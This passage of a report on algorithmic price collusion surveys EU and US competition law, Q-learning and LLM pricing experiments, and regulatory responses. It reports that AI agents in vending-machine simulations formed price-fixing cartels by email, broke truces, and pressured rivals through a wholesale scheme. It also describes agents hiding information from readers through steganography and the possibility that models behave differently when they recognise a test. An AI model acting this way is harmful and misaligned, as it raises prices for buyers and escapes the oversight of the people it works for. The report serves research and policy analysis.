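The European approach would make the most difference in a case about pooled data. If the allegations about the Atlantic City hotels are true, a European authority could argue that each hotel disclosed sensitive information through Rainmaker, knew that the others were doing the same, and stayed in the market. It would not have to infer an agreement from falling occupancy and rising rates. The hotels bought the software at different times over 14 years, but that would matter little if they knew what it did while they were using it.

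In other cases, US and European law may lead to the same result. The Las Vegas guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and a European authority would also have struggled to find an exchange between those hotels. A European authority with only parallel prices as evidence must show that coordination is the only plausible explanation, which is at least as demanding as the US requirement for evidence that tends to exclude independent conduct.

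The authorities' powers to impose fines differ more clearly. The Commission, the CMA and many national authorities can find an infringement and fine a company themselves, subject to appeal. They can also fine a vendor that does not compete with its customers, as the Lithuanian authority did with Eturas and Ofgem did with Dyball. The Court of Justice confirmed that such vendors can be fined in *AC-Treuhand* in 2015. The US Department of Justice has to go to court, and it can obtain fines under the Sherman Act only through criminal prosecution. This helps explain why RealPage paid the government no penalty, while landlords agreed to pay renters hundreds of millions of dollars in a private lawsuit.

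Europe's broader rule has rarely been tested. In 2019, the French and German authorities found little case law specific to algorithms, and the CMA's hotel investigation has not yet produced a decision. *Eturas* remains the main precedent, and the companies in the Spanish tobacco case may have had an understanding before they used the platform. US courts have not made a final finding of liability over shared pricing software either, but their cases have revealed much more about how the programs work, including the source code in *Mach v. Yardi*.

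European law is least certain when competitors knowingly buy the same program, one that uses only public data. Firms may in principle use such a program independently, but agreeing with each other to use it is price fixing. Under *Eturas*, a firm that knows about an anticompetitive plan and says nothing may be presumed to have joined it. But a firm can know that a competitor has bought the same software without knowing about any such plan, and the Court of Justice did not have to decide how much more an authority would need to prove.

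## Whether algorithms and AI agents learn to keep prices high

In the cases so far, people agreed on prices or used a common vendor. Economists have studied whether separate programs can learn to coordinate on their own, mostly in simulated markets, where researchers can examine the programs as well as the prices.

Researchers differ on what counts as collusion by a program. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, look for a strategy of rewards and punishments that makes a high price worth keeping. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a broader definition from Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, which covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without people designing them to. The difference matters in practice because a program that charges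 too much by mistake loses sales to the first rival that prices well, and its owner will probably replace it. But if a program keeps its price high because rivals would punish a cut, it may be earning as much as it can.

### How Q-learning works

Many of the early experiments used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring higher rewards. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. If two firms can each choose among 15 prices and the program remembers only the previous period's prices, its table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

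Suppose the program charges price *a* in situation *s*, earns a profit of π and ends up in a new situation, *s′*. It then updates one cell:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × best Q in *s′*].

The learning rate, α, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor from the repeated game. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, if the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best value in the new situation is 5.20, the new estimate is about 5.04.

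The last term accounts for future profit. If undercutting a rival earns a lot now but leaves every price earning little afterward, the estimate for undercutting falls. The program can therefore learn to avoid a price war without anyone defining one for it.

The program also has to experiment, because it can't evaluate a price it has never tried. It either charges the price with the highest estimate or picks one at random, and it picks at random less often as time passes. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the program still chose at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

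### What the programs do after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues let two of these programs compete in a simulated market for similar but not identical products. Because the products differ, even competing firms charge more than cost. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

To compare outcomes across experiments, the researchers used an index called the profit gain:

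Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>).

Here π is the average profit per firm, π<sub>N</sub> is the profit under competition and π<sub>M</sub> is each firm's profit if the two act as a monopoly. If a firm would earn $22 under competition and $34 under monopoly, a profit of $31 gives a gain of 75%.

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation and ran 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. Prices almost always ended up above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level. In the main experiment, only 28% of sessions ended with both programs charging the same constant price. In the other sessions, the programs settled on different prices or cycled through several.

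To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers waited for prices to settle and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both prices then rose back, usually within five to seven periods. When both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the second cut its price to about 1.54, however large the first program's cut had been. Because of this punishment, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average.

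The program that had to cut its price also priced low in the next period, when it was free to choose again. Its rival's last price was still high, so this choice makes sense only if the program's table already reflected the coming retaliation.

Two further tests support this reading. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish a price cut, priced close to the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to future profit also competed. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited set of prices the programs could choose from.

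Coordination weakened with more firms but did not disappear. The profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. It was still 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's. Random entry and exit weakened coordination the most, as theory would suggest. The gain fell below 60%, and a sizeable share of price cuts became profitable.

### Objections to the Q-learning experiments

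At mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. That would take 24 years for a firm that repriced every 15 minutes, as Trod's software did, and about ten days for one that repriced every second. But the faster firm would spend much of that time charging real customers random prices. Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that learn slowly, and they note that prices start to rise much earlier. They still regard the timescale as an open issue.

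Fish and colleagues treat the long and costly training as a barrier to adoption. They add that competitors could easily exploit a firm that used such a program, citing den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) among others. Calvano and colleagues found little room for such exploitation once the programs had settled, when even a perfect response to a rival's strategy would usually have earned less than 0.5% more. But a competitor could behave differently while the program was still learning, a case Calvano and colleagues leave to future research.

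Another objection is that high prices may come from poor learning. A program that has rarely tried undercutting may keep its price high because it hasn't learned how much undercutting earns. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. Programs without memory could not punish rivals, yet they restricted output even more than programs with memory.

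Their own results fit this explanation less well. In the main experiment, the two programs played best responses to each other in about half of the sessions. Profit gains also tended to be largest when the programs experimented extensively, even though mistakes should become rarer with more experience.

The results also depend on the program's design. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that giving Q-learning programs the information that buyers purchase less at higher prices can substantially change the outcome. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is simple and popular with computer scientists, and they acknowledged that little is known about the software firms use. Their experiments therefore show that independent programs can learn to punish price cuts, but they do not show how often commercial software does so.

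### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) had no list of the stations that bought the software, so it inferred adoption from their behaviour. It looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes, in measures associated with algorithmic pricing. For example, a station that suddenly starts changing its prices far more often has probably installed software. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available.

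Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when its local market is changing anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption by a chain's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, because a national chain's decision is less likely to reflect conditions in any one local market.

After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose only at those with local competitors, according to a 2021 working paper by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted an algorithm. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to their 2020 working paper.

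This pattern rules out some harmless explanations. If the software had only helped stations understand their customers, stations without competitors and stations that adopted it when their rival did not should have benefited too. The increase within duopolies suggests that the software weakened competition between the two stations.

The study cannot show how margins rose, because the researchers could observe prices but not the programs that set them. Some of the stations they counted as adopters may also have changed their pricing habits for other reasons. Two competing stations' programs might have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulations. They might instead have followed fixed rules, such as matching the station across the road, or come from one vendor that used both stations' data. Any of these could produce the same margins, but a shared vendor would raise the questions that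 courts considered in the hotel and rent cases.

Evidence from other industries is less direct. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The faster markup growth could reflect coordination, but firms can also raise margins by working out which customers will pay more. Several companies, including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

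### Language models and the wording of their instructions

Large language models (LLMs) don't need the long training that makes Q-learning impractical, because their developers have already trained them on huge amounts of text. Fish and colleagues tested whether LLMs would also keep prices high, starting in late 2023 with GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor.

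Two GPT-4 agents then competed for 300 periods in the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each period, an agent received its instructions, its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, the notes it wrote to itself in the previous period, and up to 100 periods of results. The results showed both firms' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. The agents could not communicate, and the instructions did not reveal that the competitor was a computer.

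The researchers instructed all agents to maximise the user's long-run profit and explore different strategies, and varied only the end of the instructions. One ending repeated that profit came first and that the agent should not undermine it. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and contained a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, across 21 runs of each. The version that stressed profit produced much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and total profits close to those of a monopoly. The version that mentioned undercutting produced an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 55%.

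The agents whose prompt stressed profit could still identify the effect of undercutting. They answered yes all 20 times the researchers asked whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more. The prompt's wording seems to have changed which considerations the model emphasised when it chose a price. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, so a seller could choose the more harmful one without suspecting anything.

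In 2025, Fish and colleagues tried to make the agents less patient, since collusion depends on valuing future profit. They took the prompt that mentioned undercutting and replaced part of it with a statement that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In 12 runs, the average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future made the model consider it more.

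*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a different result. Its patient agents set prices above the competitive level, its short-sighted agents priced competitively, and prices varied steadily with the discount factor the experimenters specified. The two findings may be compatible, because a specific discount factor is a clearer instruction than a general preference for early profit.

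### How strongly language models retaliate

Researchers can read a Q-learning program's entire strategy from its table. LLMs have no such table, so Fish and colleagues studied the agents' notes. Of the more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

An agent's notes might not reflect what drives its prices, so the researchers tested whether changing the notes changed the price. They returned to an early point in a run, erased the agent's notes and inserted a plan to avoid price wars. Across 3,024 trials, the agents charged 0.039 more on average than they originally had, or roughly 5% of the monopoly markup. When the researchers inserted plans to undercut instead, prices fell by a similar amount. Concern about price wars explains only part of the gap between the agents' prices and competitive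 ones.

The evidence of actual retaliation is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price responded to its competitor's price in the previous period. Under the instructions that stressed profit, an agent's price was about 1 cent lower when its competitor's previous price was 10 cents lower. Under the other instructions, it was about a fifth of a cent lower. The Q-learning programs responded to a forced price cut by lowering a price of 1.78 by 24 cents. The difference is large, although the comparison is imperfect because the estimates from Fish and colleagues average over ordinary price movements, while the Q-learning figure measures the response to a deliberate cut.

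An experiment that gave two competing agents different instructions supports this. One was told to protect profit, and the other was reminded about undercutting. The second agent charged less and earned more. The first charged less than it did against an agent with the same instructions, but not by enough to eliminate its rival's advantage.

Fish and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as consistent with a strategy of reward and punishment. That is fair, but the agents' responses to price cuts look too mild to fully explain why they did not undercut each other. GPT-4 may have kept prices high partly because its notes mentioned the risk of price wars, even though its competitor would not have cut prices very hard in response. Customers pay the same either way, but high prices should be easier for a bold competitor to disrupt when the actual punishment is mild.

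### Newer models and new partners

More capable models have still set prices above the competitive level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released two months earlier, using the instructions that stressed profit. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. In separate work in 2025, they found that models from Anthropic and Google also tended to charge supracompetitive prices, to varying degrees.

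GPT-5.2's average profit gain was about 43%, lower than expected from its prices. If both firms had steadily charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5 a period, but they earned 27.2 on average. Some of the agents must have charged very different prices from their competitors or priced so high that they reduced their own profits. A high average price can therefore overstate how well the agents coordinated.

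*Sticky Collusion* (2026) examined whether coordination depends on which agents are involved. In a pilot study, pairs of agents running GPT-6-Luna competed for 30 periods in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with the same instructions to protect profit. A pair counted as colluding once both agents had priced between about $1.70 and $2.32 in two periods. Three of the five pairs did so, and the other two stayed above the monopoly price of $1.93.

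The experimenters then continued each market for ten more periods in three versions. They kept both agents in the first, replaced one in the second and replaced both in the third. The new agents did not have the earlier notes. Across the three colluding pairs, both firms stayed in the price range in all 30 periods with the original agents, in 9 of 30 after one replacement and in 1 of 30 after two.

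Replacing an agent raised prices instead of restoring competition, because the new agents opened near the price ceiling in their instructions, which was above the monopoly price. An LLM's early prices are therefore poor evidence of collusion. The Q-learning programs started with random prices and learned to keep them high, whereas these agents started too high and, in some markets, came down to a level that suited both firms. Five pilot markets are too few to say how often this happens.

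### More sellers and mixed software

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that prices fell sharply as sellers were added. Three patient LLM agents priced 36% above the competitive level, four priced 11% above it, and five priced 3% above it. Five patient firms can still have enough incentive to keep prices high, so the difficulty may be finding a common price without communicating. These results are more reassuring for large online marketplaces than for the many local markets with only two or three sellers, such as a pair of petrol stations.

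Prices also depended on the type of software. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired LLM agents with Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods. The paper's explanation is that Q-learning programs cannot interpret the price patterns LLM agents use to signal cooperation. But Q-learning programs often need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a stable strategy, so unless the programs were trained beforehand, the experiment may have ended long before they could have learned to cooperate.

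Different instructions are a smaller obstacle to keeping prices high. When one firm's GPT-4 agent was told to protect profit and the other's was reminded about undercutting, both firms still charged supracompetitive prices. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT in January 2024, and that some of these help sellers set prices. Competitors could therefore use the same model with identical instructions without knowing it.

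The French and German authorities distinguished alignment through data from alignment through code, and shared models complicate that distinction. Two sellers may give the same model entirely separate data and still receive similar prices, because its training gave it a tendency to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues excluded their agents' exchanges from future training, so information could not pass between firms that way. However, the researchers could not explain where in its original training GPT-4 had acquired this tendency.

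### Auctions and divided markets

AI agents acting as buyers can similarly hurt a seller by keeping their bids low. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the full value and leave almost no profit. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often came close to this, earning 0.6% of the item's value on average, while agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5%. Perfect coordination, in which both bid close to zero and split the wins, would have earned each almost 50%.

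Agents can coordinate by dividing up a market as well as by matching prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. The LLM agents ran firms that could make several products, and they divided the market among themselves. With two products, for example, one firm might concentrate on the first and its rival on the second, so that each faces little competition.

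That outcome is not always harmful. If each firm is better at making a different product, specialisation may lower costs and would also occur under competition. Evidence of collusion would have to show that the firms avoid products they could sell profitably if they ignored how the other would react.

The rules of a simulated market can also create high prices by themselves. *Sticky Collusion* includes a trading simulation with five LLM buyers and five LLM sellers, in which the sellers can chat and a simulated chief executive presses them for higher margins. Each buyer and seller trades only one lot an hour, so a seller that undercuts the others gains nothing because it cannot sell a second lot. Without competition to bring prices back down, high prices are weak evidence that the chat helped the sellers collude.

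### When agents can email their competitors

The experiments with agents that don't communicate concern tacit collusion. Agents that can send messages may collude explicitly, as the poster sellers did. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests this in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation where several models run competing vending machines and try to make as much money as possible.

Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the later Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had. But according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs'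 other business simulations.

In a later test, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete on the same San Francisco street. The models proposed and accepted a deal even though they came from different developers.

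Keeping a deal was harder. All three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quoted on his blog. If customers choose the cheapest machine, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin would let Sol take sales from both competitors.

Opus 5 broke more truces than the other models. Andon counted 11 across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar coordination, including proposals to set price floors or divide products among the sellers.

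Opus 5 also found a way to influence competitors' prices as their supplier rather than as an equal. It started a wholesale business and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that drew on TechCrunch's report. Fable 5 had planned something similar in the earlier test, when it saw a chance to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. Manufacturers have put this kind of pressure on retailers, but none of the silent pricing experiments let an agent try it.

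These simulations are better evidence of what the models will attempt than of what would happen in a real market. Andon Labs designed the tests and told the models to maximise their balance, in a setting with no real customers and no competition authority. Counts of cartels and broken truces do not measure how much buyers overpaid, or for how long. The models may also behave differently if they recognise a simulation. TechFeed reports that this possibility gives Petersson of Andon Labs little reassurance, because nobody has established that models can reliably tell a test from a real business.

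Asking a model whether it would collude is also a weak safeguard. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no, although GPT-4 had already set prices above the competitive level in their experiments. The answer may have been correct for explicit agreements, since the agents in those experiments had no way to make one. In the vending tests, later models could make such agreements, and several did.

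## What authorities and legislators do about coordination without an agreement

No competition authority is publicly known to have punished firms because their separate pricing programs learned to keep prices high. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (November 2025) reported that there were no cases dealing specifically with AI and described tacit coordination through generative AI as possible "so far hypothetically".

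The lack of cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. If an authority found two firms' pricing programs coordinating on their own, it would generally have no infringement to announce, because the firms would have made no agreement. But some authorities have powers that don't require an agreement, and several legislatures have changed what a plaintiff must prove.

### What the OECD has concluded since 2017

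Competition officials and outside experts discussed algorithms and collusion at an OECD meeting in June 2017. According to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018), they agreed that the law already covered software that carries out an explicit agreement, while pure tacit collusion generally fell outside it. They disagreed about whether this was a gap that needed filling. Some wanted to reconsider basic antitrust concepts, and others thought too little was known about the size of the problem.

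Competition authorities have asked whether very fast price changes could be a form of communication. Suppose a seller's program raises a price for a few seconds at three in the morning to test whether a rival's program follows. If it does, both can keep the higher price during the day. Japan's competition authority has worried about such signals because the seller risks losing hardly any customers. According to the OECD, the French and German authorities thought a learning program could theoretically develop such signals by itself, and they would judge them case by case, as they do signals between people.

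By the time the OECD returned to the subject in 2023, surveys by competition authorities had found widespread use of pricing and monitoring algorithms. Yet BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, observed that the number of cases about algorithmic collusion had not grown significantly since 2017. It asked whether the authorities were missing something or whether the feared problems were taking longer to appear.

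In its 2025 note for the G7 countries, the OECD found only a few cases, mainly about price fixing, information exchange and hub-and-spoke schemes. Most of the authorities had focused on market studies, consultations and guidance, and several had hired data scientists. The OECD thought it was too early to predict how much enforcement would follow.

In its November 2025 paper, the OECD also discussed AI agents. It expected them to help small firms compete and consumers compare offers, but warned that agents acting for different firms might behave in ways that resemble market coordination. It said these systems were at an early stage and cited an assessment that they were still poor at monitoring their own reasoning. Within months, models in the vending-machine simulations were proposing price floors to one another by email, so the paper's description of what agents can do was soon out of date.

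In May 2026 the OECD cited the Q-learning experiments and the German petrol study in concluding that pricing algorithms can give firms some of what they would otherwise achieve by communicating, especially fast monitoring and credible retaliation. Rivals whose programs read public prices can be about as well informed as if they had exchanged the data directly. The OECD did not think this necessarily required a new theory of harm, since the same mechanisms explain why ordinary information exchange is dangerous.

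The same paper raises the possibility that AI agents will make coordination harder. If buyers' agents negotiate prices privately, sellers will see less of what their rivals charge, which would bring back the hidden-price problem that makes tacit collusion unstable.

### The CMA's statement on AI and collusion

The UK's CMA set out its position in *AI and collusion*, published on 4 March 2026, two days after it announced its hotel investigation. The document uses four scenarios that the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke devised. In one, algorithms carry out a cartel, as in the cases about posters, and in another, competitors exchange information through a common hub, as in the cases about shared pricing software.

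In the "predictable agent" scenario, each firm separately adopts software that reacts predictably to the market, for instance by following a price leader and punishing discounts. People choose those reactions without contacting a competitor. In the last scenario, an advanced AI system has only the goal of maximising profit and learns to coordinate by itself. The CMA accepts that the Chapter I prohibition applies to the predictable agent only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. It does not claim that autonomous learning breaks the law.

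It also discusses a risk that the silent pricing experiments could not test. Researchers have shown that AI agents told not to share sensitive information can learn to hide it inside an innocuous message about the weather, a technique called steganography. If two firms' agents did this, they would be communicating, so the case would resemble explicit collusion, but an investigator who read the messages might see nothing wrong.

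The CMA advises firms to check that competitors' confidential information does not influence their prices, even if the firms never see it. For pricing tools based on language models, it suggests testing how the model responds to different wordings of its instructions and adding explicit constraints against collusion. Testing is the more promising of the two, because GPT-4 agents charged more when their instructions stressed profit, even though the instructions never mentioned collusion. A firm could therefore add a sentence forbidding collusion and still leave in the wording that raised its prices.

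The CMA is screening markets for algorithmic collusion, partly with its own AI systems. It offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels and has extended its leniency policy to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. These incentives are unlikely to uncover autonomous collusion, because a firm has no reason to seek leniency for lawful conduct and its employees may not know that its program is coordinating with anyone.

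American and European officials have also focused on cooperation between firms. In a 2024 joint statement recounted by the OECD, the CMA, the European Commission, the Department of Justice and the FTC warned that algorithms could let competitors share sensitive information, fix prices or collude on other terms. The Justice Department's court filings on pricing software and the Commission's guidelines both keep the requirement of an agreement or, in the EU, a concerted practice.

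### Making the exchange of information the offence

Some authorities have acted against behaviour close to tacit collusion by restricting the flow of information that supports it. In 2024 Norway's competition authority fined three grocery groups, Coop, NorgesGruppen and Rema, a total of 4.9 billion kroner for letting so-called price hunters collect and share large numbers of competitors' prices several times a day.

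The chains objected that the prices were public and were current rather than planned. The authority found that the exchange had still reduced the reward for cutting a price. If a supermarket cut the price of coffee in the morning, its rivals would match it within hours, before it had won many customers. Raising a price was also less risky, because rivals could see the increase and follow. According to the OECD, an appeals tribunal upheld the decision.

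The reasoning would fit two pricing programs very well, but the legal basis would not, because the Norwegian case depended on an exchange between the chains. If each chain had used its own software to copy prices from its rivals' websites, the effect on discounts might have been the same, but there would have been no exchange to prohibit.

Proving such effects can also be difficult. Spain's competition authority found in 2019 that tobacco companies exchanged sales data through their distributor's platform, but a Spanish court annulled the decision in 2025. The judges wanted evidence of how the market would have developed without the data. They noted that some alleged effects continued after companies lost access to the data, and that others supposedly began in 2008, although the exchange dated from the late 1990s. An authority trying to show harm from learning algorithms would face similar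 questions about what prices would have been without them.

Legislators can remove part of this burden. In 2015 South Korea's Supreme Court ruled in a case about instant noodles that the competition authority could not infer a cartel from an exchange of information alone. Parliament responded in 2020 by adding information exchange to the statute on collusion. The authority first used the new provision against four banks that had exchanged details of their lending limits, and the banks have appealed. The OECD reports that Mexico made a comparable change in 2025. Under both reforms, authorities no longer have to prove an agreement beyond the exchange itself, but they must still show that firms shared information.

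### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, passed in 1914, prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements. Courts accept that it covers some conduct the Sherman Act does not, and the FTC has used it against firms that invited a competitor to fix prices and got no answer. In 2010, for example, the agency settled with the truck-rental company U-Haul over such an invitation to its rival Budget. If an AI agent emailed a competitor to propose a price floor, its deployer might face a similar case even if the competitor refused.

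The FTC tried and failed to use Section 5 against coordination without any agreement. In 1979 it brought a case against the four US producers of lead additives for petrol (Ethyl, Du Pont, PPG and Nalco). Each had adopted some combination of three practices: announcing price increases well in advance, quoting prices that included delivery regardless of distance, and promising customers that no other buyer would get a better deal.

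These practices make coordination easier. A producer that announces on 1 March that its price will rise on 1 May can see whether its rivals announce the same increase, and can withdraw the announcement before losing a sale if they do not. The promise about other buyers discourages secret discounts, because the producer would have to give the same discount to everyone who held the promise. The FTC ordered the producers to change the practices without claiming that they had agreed to any of this.

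In 1984 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit set aside the FTC's order in *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC* (*Ethyl*). The judges held that where there is no agreement, the FTC must show at least some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the absence of a legitimate business reason. The additive producers had ordinary reasons for their practices, some of which began when Ethyl was the only seller and had nobody to coordinate with. The judges also wanted businesses to be able to tell in advance what the FTC would consider unfair.

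Under the *Ethyl* test, a firm that buys a pricing program to increase its profits has an obvious legitimate reason for doing so. The FTC would have a stronger case if it found an email in which a manager asked engineers to make the program punish rivals for discounting until they stopped. It might also succeed if a firm had paid for a feature that helped it only by making its prices easier for rivals to follow. But if nobody intended coordination and the program learned it on its own, the FTC would probably have no evidence to satisfy the test.

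In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC took a broader view of its powers and listed practices that facilitate tacit coordination among its examples of potentially unfair methods, but a policy statement cannot overrule a court. Even a successful case would normally end with an order about future conduct rather than a fine, and private plaintiffs cannot sue under Section 5.

### Market investigations in the UK and Germany

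The CMA's most useful power against autonomous coordination may be the market investigation, which involves no accusation. The CMA examines whether any feature of a market harms competition and, if so, can impose remedies. According to its 2026 statement, it need not establish whether the businesses reached a common understanding, or whether that understanding was tacit or explicit.

Its predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power against the British cement industry in 2014. It concluded that the structure of the market and the conduct of the three largest producers allowed them to coordinate, though it did not accuse them of running a cartel. It required one producer, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a cement plant so that a new competitor could enter. It also decided to delay the publication of industry sales data and to stop producers from sending all their customers the same letter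 announcing a price increase.

These measures answer much of Turner's objection that a court cannot order a firm to ignore its rivals. The producers could still choose their own prices and consider how the others would respond, but the Competition Commission changed how many rivals they had and what they could learn about them. In a market with learning algorithms, the CMA might similarly restrict a data feed or limit how quickly programs may respond, if it could show the measure would help.

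However, the CMA cannot use a market investigation to fine firms for prices they have already charged, so a firm that profits from coordination keeps the money. Kaplow's argument for prohibiting tacit collusion depends on deterrence, which these investigations largely do not provide. An investigation also takes well over a year, and the pricing programs might have changed by then.

Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023, through section 32f of its competition act. If the authority studies a sector and finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition, it can impose remedies on firms that contribute to it, even if none has broken the law. The disruption must normally have lasted or recurred for three years and be unlikely to disappear within the next two. The section lists uniform or coordinated conduct as a possible cause.

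One of the listed remedies is a ban on disclosing information unilaterally where this encourages parallel behaviour. The ban could apply to a firm that publishes its future prices in a form that mainly helps competitors' software. It would do little if the programs needed only the prices that customers must see in order to buy. The authority opened its first proceeding under section 32f in March 2025, into the use of published price information in the wholesale fuel market.

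Japan's law offers another way to act against coordination without an agreement among customers when their pricing software comes from a dominant vendor. According to the OECD, the Japanese authority considers that a vendor may be guilty of private monopolisation if it supplies the great majority of the pricing algorithms in a market and coordinates its customers' prices without their knowledge. This approach is unavailable where firms use separate programs from different suppliers.

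### New state laws in the United States

Congress has not changed the Sherman Act's agreement requirement, but several states have passed laws on pricing algorithms. Most of these laws deal with shared software and change what a plaintiff must prove about it.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data, including public data, to recommend or influence a price or other commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, so a plaintiff must still prove a conspiracy.

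A second prohibition goes further by barring anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing others into adopting its recommendations. The plaintiff must prove coercion but not an agreement among competitors. The law does not define coercion, so courts will have to decide how much pressure qualifies. Coercion would be easier to prove against a vendor that threatened to cancel a landlord's contract for rejecting recommendations than against one whose advisers only telephoned the landlord's manager.

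The bill also makes it easier to begin a lawsuit. A plaintiff under California's antitrust statute must plausibly allege an agreement, but need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. This rule applies whether or not the complaint involves software. It can help plaintiffs obtain evidence about a program they cannot yet inspect, which the Atlantic City hotel guests needed. Plaintiffs must still prove the agreement at trial.

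New York's law covers only housing and took effect in December 2025. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting information such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, processing it, and recommending rents or other terms. If a landlord knowingly or with reckless disregard sets rents based on those recommendations, the law treats this as an agreement not to compete.

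The landlord's use of the software therefore takes the place of the rim, the agreement among competitors that a federal plaintiff would have to prove. Suppose two landlords in Albany subscribe to the same rent program and neither knows who the program's other customers are. A federal court would probably see two separate contracts. Under the New York law, each landlord's liability would depend on whether it knew, or recklessly ignored, that the program combined different landlords' information.

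New York's law does not distinguish between public and nonpublic data, which makes it stricter than the federal judgment against RealPage. RealPage sued New York in November 2025, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment because the software's recommendations are speech. The argument is strongest for recommendations that rely on public information, since a consultant who reads advertised rents and advises a landlord what to charge does something similar. New York can reply that it regulates how competitors set prices, and that antitrust law has always restricted some conversations.

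Connecticut chose a narrower rule in a housing act passed in late 2025. The act forbids using software to set rents or occupancy levels if the software calculates them from nonpublic competitor data. A tenant or the state would have to show what data the program used, but not that the landlords had a common understanding. Landlords can avoid the prohibition by using a program that relies on public listings.

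None of these three laws clearly covers two firms that each train their own program on public prices. In California and New York, the plaintiff must identify a shared method or a service that gathers data from several landlords, and in Connecticut the data must be nonpublic. A general-purpose language model that competing sellers use might count as a common pricing algorithm in California if it uses competitors' prices, but the plaintiff would still need to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

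### Harrington's proposal to prohibit certain algorithms

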